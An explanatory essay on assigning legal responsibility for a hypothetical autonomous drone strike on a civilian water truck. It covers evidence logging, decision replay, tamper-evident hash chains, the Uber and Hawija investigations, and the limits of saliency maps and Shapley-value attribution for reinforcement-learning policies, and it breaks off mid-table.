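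Attributing the strike to the state should be simple in the truck case. Kuwali writes in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* that a state is responsible for the wrongful acts of its armed forces even when a machine carries them out. The claimant would not have to identify the programmer or officer whose decision caused the strike.

Proving a breach is harder. The duties of precaution and proportionality depend on what was feasible and what the attacker could expect, so foreseeability matters here too. The test is what a reasonable attacker would have known, rather than what the accused had in mind. Kuwali suggests asking whether the state reviewed the weapon properly, whether people supervised it, and whether they used it within predictable limits.

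Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If the drone's reviewers never tested it on civilian trucks, the state may have breached this duty before the drone flew. A claimant could show this from the test records without explaining why the policy assigned a probability of 0.70 to striking.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when a drone operates under jamming, only what people did before launch remains relevant to liability, and nobody may be able to verify afterwards what the drone detected or attacked. Records from before launch may be enough to establish a breach by a state, but they are less likely to establish that a particular person intended a particular attack.

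### Claims against the manufacturer

Kuwali describes a proposed "chain of responsibility" in which designers and manufacturers answer for defects, negligence and inadequate safeguards. A claimant would have to show that the drone was defective or that the company was careless, and that this caused the harm. A network that misclassifies water tanks as launch tubes could be defective. A policy that does exactly what it was rewarded for in training could also be defective, if a careful company would have penalised mistaken strikes more heavily.

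Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. Kwik and Van Engers note that this is mostly confined to product liability and that several scholars reject it for military uses. Courts have also protected weapons makers. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court dismissed claims over Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes had shot down. The defendants included companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A claim over the water truck could fail in the same way before anybody examined the software.

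Criminal charges against the company's staff face a different obstacle, the need to prove purpose. Under article 25 of the Rome Statute, supplying the means for a crime counts as assistance only if the supplier acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who knew of a flaw and hoped it would never matter did not have that purpose. International negotiators have so far added little to this law, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the latest text from the UN expert group for assigning no responsibility to companies.

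### If nobody can explain the weapon

Kwik and Van Engers argue that an opaque weapon may shield its users from punishment. The law does not usually punish people for outcomes they could not foresee. If nobody understands how the policy gets from sensor readings to a strike, the person who launched the drone can say they could not have anticipated the error. They add that even *dolus eventualis* would not help a prosecutor if the user was completely unaware of the risk, because it requires that awareness.

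The argument also applies to causation. If a gust of wind blows a missile into an apartment block, the person who launched it has still legally caused the deaths, because a reasonable person could have foreseen the wind. If nobody can establish what made the drone strike the truck, a court cannot decide whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the cause. Bo likewise warns that a black box may make the causation test impossible to apply.

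Kwik and Van Engers illustrate the problem of intent with *United States v. Coscia*, in which a trader used an algorithm to place false orders and manipulate a market. The court could establish his intent because a witness testified that he had asked for software that did this. If he had instead asked for a program that maximised profit, and it had learned by itself to place false orders, a conviction would have been much less likely. A deep RL weapon resembles this second program. Its designers reward it for destroying launchers, and if the policy learns to strike anything with a hot engine, there may be no such instruction for a prosecutor to find.

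The argument's weakest step is from "nobody can explain the error" to "nobody could foresee it". Greipl distinguishes predictability, which concerns what a system will do, from explainability, which concerns why. An army could test the policy on a thousand simulated water trucks and count the strikes without understanding any of them. If the policy struck 20, the army would know the risk. Kwik and Van Engers themselves accept that a commander needs to understand how the weapon is likely to behave in the situation at hand, not exactly how the algorithm works.

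However, testing cannot cover every situation, and the argument is stronger for errors outside the tests. If the simulator contained no water trucks, an investigator would have no count to consult and would have to ask whether it was reasonable to leave the trucks out, given that the army planned to use the drone on roads where civilians drive.

The main reply to the foreseeability argument is that knowingly fielding an unpredictable weapon can itself be the fault. The relevant decision is then the decision to use the drone, which people had time to consider. Kwik and Van Engers cite the view that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably, and they conclude that a state arguably cannot lawfully use a fully opaque weapon. Such conclusions have motivated proposals to require explainability.

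This reply is strong against a state, whose duties include choosing suitable weapons, but weak against an individual at the ICC, because someone who knows that a weapon is unpredictable is therefore not virtually certain of what it will do. A recklessness standard fits better, since the fault lies in taking a known risk, but it may not be enough either. Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article in which Bo found that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines share targeting, because autonomy changes what the people can know.

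Explanations obtained before deployment could help investigators assign responsibility. Salmanowitz expected operators to study a weapon's explanations in simulated tests and then choose which tasks to delegate to it, so that investigators could trace responsibility to whoever made that choice. Kwik and Van Engers similarly reason that a user who knew what could trigger a fatal error, and deployed the weapon anyway, has "caused" the result. However, the Asser Institute (2024), summarising later work by Kwik and Van Engers, notes that more explainable models can be less reliable, which would mean more errors to account for.

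A standard of virtual certainty discourages an army from studying its drone closely, because prosecutors can use the findings as evidence against officers who would otherwise have remained ignorant. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target does not have this effect, and neither does a test of what a commander should have known.

### The facts that each route needs

The facts below concern either the network or people. In a war crimes case, a fact about the network usually matters only if the accused knew it. Whether a court should believe an explanation from the army or company under investigation is a separate problem.

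| Question | In the truck case | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the drone detect, and what did its software identify? | Did the camera image contain anything that ruled out a launcher? | Investigators looking for the cause; claimants against the state (verification) or the manufacturer (defect) |
| Which inputs led to the strike? | Would engine heat alone have produced a probability near 0.70? | Investigators trying to prevent a repetition; claimants against the manufacturer |
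| Did the people nearby matter? | Would the probability have been lower with people close by than on an empty road? | Claimants against the state (proportionality and precautions); prosecutors of a disproportionate attack, if the accused knew the answer |
| Was the fault known from testing, and who knew? | Did a test report mention strikes on tank trucks, and did the commander receive it? | Everyone: it bears on knowledge, on what a commander should have known, on the weapon review and on the company's care |
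| What did the person who launched the drone intend and expect? | What were the orders and target settings, and how many civilian trucks use that road? | Prosecutors of a war crime; claimants against the state, for what was reasonable to expect |
| Did a subordinate commit a crime? | Did the drone team want the civilian trucks hit? | Prosecutors relying on command responsibility |
| Could anyone have stopped the strike? | Was there a working link, and did anyone have time to use it? | Prosecutors of a crime by omission; claimants against the state (duty to cancel) |
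| Would a different human choice have prevented the strike? | Would a second pass, another route or a heavier training penalty for mistaken strikes have saved the truck? | Prosecutors and claimants who must prove causation; claimants against the state (feasible precautions) |
| Do other weapons run the same software? | Are other drones with this policy still flying? | The state, under its duty to prevent a repetition |

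## What must have been recorded for the decision to be reconstructed?

To find out whether engine heat alone would have made the drone strike the truck, an investigator must rerun the drone's network with the other inputs changed. The investigator must first check that the network reproduces the original decision from the original inputs, which is called replay. If replay fails, any explanation may describe a different network or a different moment.

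### How replay works

In the truck case, an investigator would take five steps:

1. Load the weights that the drone was carrying onto a computer like the drone's.
2. Set the network's memory to the state it was in just before the decision.
3. Enter the numbers that the policy received for engine heat, shape and people nearby.
4. Run the network once and compare the result with the logged probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.
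5. Repeat the choice of action.

The last step is trivial to reconstruct if the software always takes the most likely action. If it chooses at random, it draws a number between 0 and 1. It might strike if the number is below 0.70, search if it is between 0.70 and 0.95, and abort if it is higher. The draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The investigator therefore needs either a log of the draw or the seed and the number of earlier draws. With the draw, the investigator can also work out what the drone would have done had one input been different.

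| Record | What an investigator cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Exact network weights | Run the network that made the decision; another version may give the same truck a different probability |
| Raw sensor data | Check whether the vision software misread the water tank |
| Preprocessed input (the numbers that reached the policy) | Replay the policy directly; recomputing the numbers requires the raw data and the original preprocessing software |
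| Memory state | Reproduce a decision that depended on something earlier in the flight, unless the log goes back to launch |
| Random seed or draw | Get from the three probabilities to the action |
| Mission settings | Separate the policy's contribution from that of a target list, search area or firing threshold that a person chose |
| Clock | Match a heat reading to the right video frame, or the log to a bystander's phone footage |

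A replay that returns 0.70 is good evidence that the weights, memory and inputs belong together. If it returns 0.31, the investigator may have the wrong software version, or a record may be missing or altered. But a successful replay does not prove that the log is genuine, because anyone who has the network can run it on invented inputs and save a forged log that replays perfectly.

### Small differences between chips

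The same weights and inputs can give slightly different results on different computers, because computers round after nearly every calculation and chips differ in the order in which they add up a network's millions of numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 and rounds to 1.00 both times, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

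Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, ran three image classifiers on nine machines with different processors. Repeated runs on one machine gave identical outputs, but the machines fell into at least four groups whose outputs differed in the last decimal places. Such differences usually don't change the answer the software picks. To find cases where they did, the researchers altered images until the network's two leading answers were almost tied, which would rarely happen with ordinary images. One altered image of a handwritten digit was classified as a 9 on an Intel processor and as a 4 on an AMD one. Among 100 such images for each classifier, the answer depended on the machine for 48, 12 and 3 of them.

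With probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25, a change in the seventh decimal place would not alter the drone's most likely action, but it could if the probabilities of striking and searching had both been close to 0.475. An investigator whose laptop returned "search" in that case should not conclude that someone had falsified the log. Rounding differences can also build up through the drone's memory, which carries them from one step to the next. A drone that decides 30 times a second takes 36,000 steps in 20 minutes. If the log includes the memory state at each step, the investigator can restart from the recorded value each time, which prevents errors from building up.

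The simplest remedy is to keep a spare copy of the drone's computer. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of language models, notes that if the model, software and device are fixed, a checker can run the model once and require the outputs to match exactly. Otherwise the checker has to allow small differences and rely on statistics. *EigenAI* (2026) likewise restricts exact repetition to a single chip architecture.

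Even then, keeping the weights may not be enough. Schlögl and colleagues also tested software for phones and other small devices, which first converts a network into a plan of calculations. One plan gave identical results on all three test machines, but plans prepared on different machines gave different results even when the same machine ran them. An army should therefore preserve the plan of calculations that was on the drone as well as the original network.

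Engineers are reducing the problem. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) made the outputs of a network's linear layers bit-for-bit identical on three generations of graphics chips, but leaves matching them across manufacturers as an open problem. *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides a tool for checking any step of a language model's training on Nvidia, Apple and other common hardware. A weapon's designers could require exact replay from the start, which would be much easier than trying to achieve it after a death.

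### How much data to keep

Suppose the drone searches for 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, with a greyscale camera that records 640 by 480 pixels, one byte each, 30 times a second. Uncompressed, the video takes up

$$640 \times 480 \times 30 \times 1{,}200 \approx 11.1 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or about 11 GB. Now suppose that the preprocessing software reduces each frame, together with the other sensor readings, to 512 numbers of four bytes each. These take up

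$$512 \times 4 \times 30 \times 1{,}200 \approx 73.7 \text{ million bytes}$$

or about 74 MB, which is 150 times less.

The small log is enough to replay the policy, but not to check whether perception was wrong. If the 512 numbers encode "launcher-like shape", the replay will return 0.70 whether the camera was pointing at a launcher or a water tank.

Both logs would fit on a cheap memory card, so limited storage doesn't justify keeping only the small one. Transmission is harder, because over a radio link that carries one million bits a second, the small log would take about ten minutes to send and the video more than 24 hours. Compressing the video would help, but the usual formats discard detail, and the network might produce a different output from the compressed image. One compromise is to keep the small log for the whole flight and the raw video for only the last 30 seconds before a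 strike, which adds about 276 MB. This would preserve the image of the truck but not images of anything the drone had passed earlier.

### The Uber investigation

Investigators have already reconstructed an automated decision that ended in a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

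Uber gave the investigators data covering the car's 39 minutes on public roads and, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. From these they assembled a timeline:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Did not place her on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
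| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between those two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
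| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

To explain the crash, the investigators needed to know how Uber had designed the system as well as the labels. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It also was not designed to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. When the delay ended, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than the design allowed, and the system did not brake hard merely to soften an impact.

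In the truck case, an equivalent timeline could list the inputs and the 0.70, but there might be no written rule connecting them. The Uber investigators could trace the wrong predictions to rules that engineers had chosen, whereas a deep RL policy's rule is spread across its weights. The car had also logged its intermediate results, so the investigators didn't have to replay a network to establish the sequence of events. If a drone logged the outputs of its vision software and policy, and what the weapon did, investigators could likewise locate many faults without rerunning any of its software.

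The car also carried recorders that Volvo had installed, which kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data. The NTSB found their readings of the car's motion consistent with Uber's. The Volvo data could not confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman, so that part of the timeline comes from Uber's own records.

Volvo then simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off while Uber's system drove, would have responded. It ran 20 simulations, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

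A camera facing the operator recorded her looking down towards where she had put her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. An investigation of the truck strike would similarly need records of what the people involved did, such as the orders and the test reports.

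### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that if a robot has a component that reasons explicitly about ethics, the recorder could also store that component's internal states, which would allow an investigator to discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. The internal states of a deep RL policy are long lists of numbers, so recording them would preserve the evidence but not explain the decision.

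In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. The recorder stores the robot's clock time alongside its own in case the two disagree.

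A drone could meet the draft standard while recording little more than times and checksums, so an investigator might not be able to replay its decision. Camera images, the robot's version number, and its decisions and the reasons for them are all optional. The draft has no dedicated field for a network's memory state or random seed, although manufacturers can add their own fields.

An investigator would also have to combine the log with what people remember. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident in which a volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and witnesses and considered their testimony alongside the black box data. A strike by an unsupervised drone might leave no witness on the attacker's side, which would make the log more important and harder to check.

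### The Glassbox framework

Some checks do not require looking inside the network. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) propose translating a value into progressively more concrete norms until each one is a testable condition on a system's inputs or outputs, which monitors then check. In their example of mortgage-advice software, respecting privacy can mean using only the personal information that the tax agency already has, and a monitor can check which data enter the system.

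For the drone, "protect civilians" might become "strike only inside the assigned area" and "do not strike if the sensors register more than three people nearby". An investigator could check both conditions against the log without knowing how the policy works. The method also requires people to state in advance what they mean by protecting civilians, which is useful evidence of what they expected.

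The rules on targeting concern the world outside the drone. A monitor could confirm that the software had reported a launcher before every strike, but it would still pass the attack on the water truck. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on eleven interviews with Dutch military stakeholders, similarly finds that the framework helps turn abstract norms into behaviour that people can audit, but remains limited when applied to distinction, proportionality and necessity.

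### Why weapons lose their records

Uber's car survived its crash, but a drone that is itself the munition may destroy its recorder along with the target. Designers could armour the recorder, eject it before the final dive or transmit the log before impact. Armour and ejection add weight and cost, which matter for a cheap weapon used in large numbers, and someone would still have to retrieve the recorder from territory the enemy may control.

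A weapon cannot transmit its log if the enemy jams the radio link. One officer told Schipper that remotely controlled systems are vulnerable because they have to send high-resolution images, often over poor connections. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because these weapons don't depend on such links. The conditions that lead an army to choose an autonomous weapon therefore often prevent the weapon from transmitting its log.

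The enemy may also recover the log, which could reveal how the drone searches and what it attacks. Designers can reduce this risk with public-key encryption, in which the drone carries a key that can only encrypt the data and the army keeps the key that decrypts it. But then the victims' investigators cannot read the log either. Ukrainian officials could read the target types in the computer recovered in Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted it. If a state at war agreed to deposit a copy of the decryption key with an independent body, investigators could still get access.

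### Detecting changes to the log

The army that launched the drone will usually hold whatever records survive, and it may want to change them. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same one. The recorder computes a fingerprint for each record $r_i$ together with the fingerprint before it:

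$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data. Suppose record 35,990 of 36,000 lists four people near the truck, and an officer changes the number to zero. The fingerprint of that record changes, and so does every later one, including the last. Anyone who has a copy of the original last fingerprint can detect the change.

If no outsider has a copy of the fingerprints, an officer who alters the log can hide the change by recomputing the rest of the chain, which takes about a second. The drone or its operators therefore have to send fingerprints to someone the army does not control. A fingerprint is more practical to send than the log, because its 32 bytes can get through a brief gap in the jamming and do not disclose the video or the tactics. The army could also deposit a fingerprint of the network's weights before launch, which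 would prevent it from substituting a safer network afterwards. The checksum in Winfield and van Maris's draft standard does not provide this protection, because it uses a non-cryptographic hash, which is suitable for detecting accidental damage but not deliberate forgery.

A fingerprint protects only the records that came before it. If the last fingerprint reaches outsiders a minute before the strike, the army can still rewrite the records of that final minute. The chain also can't expose a record that was false from the beginning, for example because the software logged a launcher whenever the drone fired.

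### Who controls the evidence

A Dutch case involving a piloted aircraft shows that an investigation can depend on who holds the recordings. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, causing at least 70 civilian casualties. The commission of inquiry into the strike (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025) reports that it spent a year and a half asking the defence ministry for video from another flight the next morning. The ministry replied in 2022 that the video did not exist because someone had recorded over it a day later. In March 2025, after the commission had published its report, the ministry found the video at an air base.

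The footage showed a destroyed industrial zone and heavy damage to the neighbouring residential area. The commission kept its main conclusion but sharpened several others. It now found that the detachment commander should have reported suspected civilian casualties, and that prosecutors would have opened an investigation immediately if he had. It could not determine whether the ministry had deliberately misled it. The commission needed the power to search for the video. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody had altered the recording.

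It also wanted a follow-up inquiry to be able to question soldiers under oath. Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2025), a letter to parliament, explains why the minister refused. The Dutch Safety Board has that power, but the law bars it from investigating incidents in war or armed conflict. The minister also withheld one video of the attack itself because it revealed too much about how F-16s operate.

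Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article, calls for independent investigations of incidents involving AI weapons, with binding access to the evidence, modeled on international aviation rules. It also proposes requiring states to disclose targeting algorithms for reviews after strikes. Secrecy is the obvious objection, but investigators with security clearance could examine a network without publishing it. The aviation model is less helpful to anyone seeking compensation, because the NTSB does not assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. The family of someone killed beside the water truck might therefore need access to the underlying records as well as the investigators' report.

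## Which parts of the input led to the strike?

Investigators who can replay the drone's decision can try to estimate how much the engine heat, the launcher-like shape and the people nearby each contributed to the 0.70. Researchers call this feature attribution. The features can be named quantities, as in the truck case, or the pixels of a camera image. For images, the usual result is a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which colour marks the areas that most influenced the output.

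### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map shows gradients. For each pixel $x_i$, software calculates $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which an output $f$, such as the drone's score for striking, changes as the pixel gets brighter. This is easy to compute, because training a network involves the same kind of calculation. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the strike probability rises steeply as an engine warms from 40 to 60 °C and then levels off, the gradient for heat is zero at 90 °C, even though a cold engine would have made a strike much less likely.

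Gradient maps of game-playing agents also tend to be hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the image at a time instead and measured how much the network's output changed. They chose blurring because a grey square would add edges and colour of its own, to which the network might react. If $\pi_u(I)$ is the list of raw action scores for the original image and $\pi_u(I')$ the list for the blurred one, the importance of the patch at position $(i,j)$ is half the sum of the squared changes:

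$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

The network turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Scores of 2.64 for striking, 1.61 for searching and 0 for aborting give the drone's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If blurring the tank lowers the strike score by 1 and doesn't change the others, the strike probability falls to 0.46, and $S = 0.5$. If blurring a patch of sky raises all three scores by 1, the probabilities don't change, but $S = 1.5$, so the map would show the sky as three times as important as the tank.

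Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, noticed the same problem in chess. Removing a queen changes the value of nearly every move, so earlier methods highlighted the queen even when it had nothing to do with the move in question. Their method, SARFA, isolates the chosen action:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the fall in the chosen action's probability, which Puri and colleagues calculate from Q-values. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the change alters the probabilities of the remaining actions relative to one another. With the drone's scores, the sky now gets 0. The tank has $\Delta p = 0.24$ and $K = 1$, so it gets 0.38.

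The $K$ term is less useful in an investigation. Suppose that blurring another patch also lowers the strike probability by 0.24, but does so by making the drone more likely to abort. That patch's importance is 0.34, lower than the tank's, although it mattered just as much to whether the drone fired. A lawyer would probably be more interested in the patch that had kept the drone from aborting.

Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% without maps, and 41% with maps from the blurring method's formula. This is good evidence that SARFA highlights pieces that matter in the position. It is weaker evidence about why the chess program chose the move, because a program could find the right move for reasons that would not help a person.

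These maps also cover only the current image, not what an agent holds in memory. Greydanus and colleagues shrank their agents' memory values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle, but they acknowledged that the agents might have been sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Shapley values

The drone in the truck case has only three inputs, so an investigator can calculate each one's share in the decision exactly. The usual method comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who produced it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) analyses how to apply this method to policies. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the probability of the action.

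The calculation needs $v(C)$, the strike probability when the policy has only the inputs in the set $C$. Suppose the values are these:

| Inputs available | Strike probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Heat | 0.20 |
| Shape | 0.50 |
| Heat and shape | 0.70 |

Adding the people nearby never changes any of them. The 0.10 is the drone's average strike probability across the situations it meets, which leaves a rise of 0.60 to divide among the parts of the input.

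If heat comes first, it adds 0.10 and shape then adds 0.50. If shape comes first, it adds 0.40 and heat then adds 0.20. Averaging over the two orders gives heat 0.15 and shape 0.45, while people get 0. The general formula for input $i$ out of the full set $F$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $C$ come before $i$.

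Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole change. An input that never makes a difference must get nothing, and two inputs that always make the same difference must get equal shares. If two payoffs are added together, each input's share of the total must be the sum of its shares of the two payoffs.

Heat's share of 0.15 is an average and does not measure what would happen without the heat reading. When the shape is available, removing the heat reading lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.50, a fall of 0.20. A court would learn more from the four probabilities in the table than from the shares.

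To explain why the drone was likely to strike, an investigator must also apply the method to the probability of a strike. Applying it to the Q-value would instead explain how much reward the network predicted from a strike. Beechey and colleagues show the difference with a small grid in which the best move is always north. They calculated Shapley values for the Q-value of that move. In one square, the agent's vertical position got −0.5, because knowing it lowered the predicted reward from 8.5 to 8. But the position had no influence on the agent's behaviour, since it would have gone north anyway.

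### How to leave an input out

A trained network needs a number for every input, so an investigator testing the effect of heat alone must still choose values for the shape and the people. The two common ways of choosing these values can give the inputs different shares of the same decision.

The marginal method keeps the known values and draws the missing ones from other situations at random, whether or not the combination makes sense:

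$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(\text{strike} \mid o_C,\, O_{\bar{C}})\bigr]$$

Here $o_C$ stands for the known values and $O_{\bar{C}}$ for the randomly drawn ones. The conditional method averages only over situations in which the known values actually occurred together:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(\text{strike} \mid O) \,\big|\, O_C = o_C\bigr]$$

Suppose that in training every launcher had a crew beside it, no other vehicle had people nearby, and heat was unrelated to either, so that the four probabilities in the table hold under both methods. The network's output does not depend on whether people are nearby. But under the conditional method, the presence of people implies a launcher-like shape, so "people" alone raises the strike probability from 0.10 to 0.50, exactly as the shape does. Once either feature is known, adding the other does not change the probability.

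| Input | Marginal share | Conditional share |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.15 | 0.167 |
| Shape | 0.45 | 0.217 |
| People | 0 | 0.217 |

Both columns are calculated correctly, and each adds up to 0.60 apart from rounding. The marginal column shows which inputs the network uses, and the conditional column shows which inputs carry information about its decision. If an expert reported the 0.217 without explaining this difference, a court might wrongly conclude that the presence of people had made the drone more likely to fire.

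Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, nevertheless prefer the conditional method, because random filling can produce combinations that could never occur, and a network's response to an impossible input is hard to interpret. They also expect few inputs to go unused, since neural networks tend to make some use of everything they receive. These are fair points about a network with many related inputs. But to judge whether this drone took account of people, I would trust the marginal method, because it gives zero to any input the network does not use.

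The result also depends on the choice of comparison situations. The drone's average strike probability might be 0.10 on ordinary roads, which leaves 0.60 to divide among the parts of the input. On a test range full of launchers, the average might be 0.60, which leaves only 0.10.

### Policies with hundreds of inputs

Exact Shapley values require $v(C)$ for every possible set of inputs. Three inputs have 8 possible sets, but the 512 numbers in each frame of the drone's small log have $2^{512}$, or about $10^{154}$. Researchers therefore estimate the values. One method in SHAP, a widely used software package, is to sample sets of inputs.

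In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train two more networks. One learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from partly hidden inputs, and the other learns to predict the shares. They tested this on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, which is small enough to calculate the right answers, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. For a probability, this still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, which would be large compared with heat's 0.15.

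The largest version had 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Training stabilized in about as many steps as in smaller versions, but nobody could compute the exact values needed to check the shares. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low training error for the second network shows only that it has learned to explain the first network's approximations. An expert who used this method on a real weapon would present one network's estimate of another network's estimate of the policy.

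The method also needs a large sample of the situations the policy encounters. The log of a single flight is a poor substitute, so investigators would probably need the manufacturer's simulator.

### Tests on game-playing agents

To test an attribution method, researchers need a case in which they already know the right answer. Greydanus and colleagues created one by deliberately training flawed agents. They trained these agents on three Atari games with a row of pixels added at the top of the screen to show the move a strong player would make. They trained other agents with random values in the same pixels. Both kinds of agent played equally convincingly, but the saliency maps of the first kind highlighted the hints in all three games. When 31 students watched videos of two Breakout agents, 48% thought that the agent trained with hints had the more robust strategy. That share fell to 26%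 after they saw the saliency maps.

Saliency maps may help investigators find faults that anyone would recognise. If the drone's map highlighted a timestamp in the corner of the image, investigators would know that something had gone wrong in training. Maps that highlight sensible places are harder to interpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents from saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with a further experiment.

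Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims in Toybox, a version of the Atari games that researchers can rearrange. Successful Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks and send the ball through it. The map of one such agent was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so the map did not support a general claim about tunnels.

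In Amidar, a maze game, the map kept highlighting the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its play. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes damaged the agent's play to differing degrees, while the brightness over the score stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in the agent's results and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The researchers also measured the distances to enemies and found no support for a third claim, that nearby enemies were more salient than distant ones, which had looked plausible to people watching the game.

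They tested one agent per game, so other agents might have passed. But an expert could easily make the same mistake in the truck case by pointing to a bright patch over the water tank and testifying that the drone mistook the tank for a launch tube. The map shows only that those pixels affected the output. The expert's explanation is a hypothesis that someone would have to test, for example by replaying the decision with tanks of other shapes and in other positions.

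A map should at least depend on what the network learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check that replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the map changes. Some methods for explaining image classifiers failed. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the check on agents for four games, with 1,000 game states per game. Most of the methods they tried passed. The blurring method responded only weakly when they randomised the last layer, which produces the action scores. It did much better on the check when they changed its formula to measure only the chosen action.

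Huber and colleagues also tested whether the pixels highlighted by a saliency map affected the agent's choice of action. They covered the whole image, uncovered it 84 pixels at a time in the order given by the map, and measured how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. Higher scores are better. In Pac-Man, SARFA maps made with black patches scored 1.70 when the image was covered in black, compared with 0.06 for random maps. When the image was covered in random noise, they scored −0.74, compared with −0.22 for random maps. SARFA maps made with noise did well in the noise test (1.12) but scored about the same as random maps in the black test.

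A saliency map shows how the network reacts to one particular way of hiding parts of the input, such as covering them with black patches or replacing them with noise. Neither resembles anything the drone would encounter on a road, and two experts who chose different methods could bring different maps to court.

### Why a share does not predict behaviour

Even an exact attribution may not show what the network would do if an input changed slightly. For example, two policies might take only the number of people nearby as input, with two, three and four people equally common in the comparison situations.

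| People nearby | Strike probability, policy A | Strike probability, policy B |
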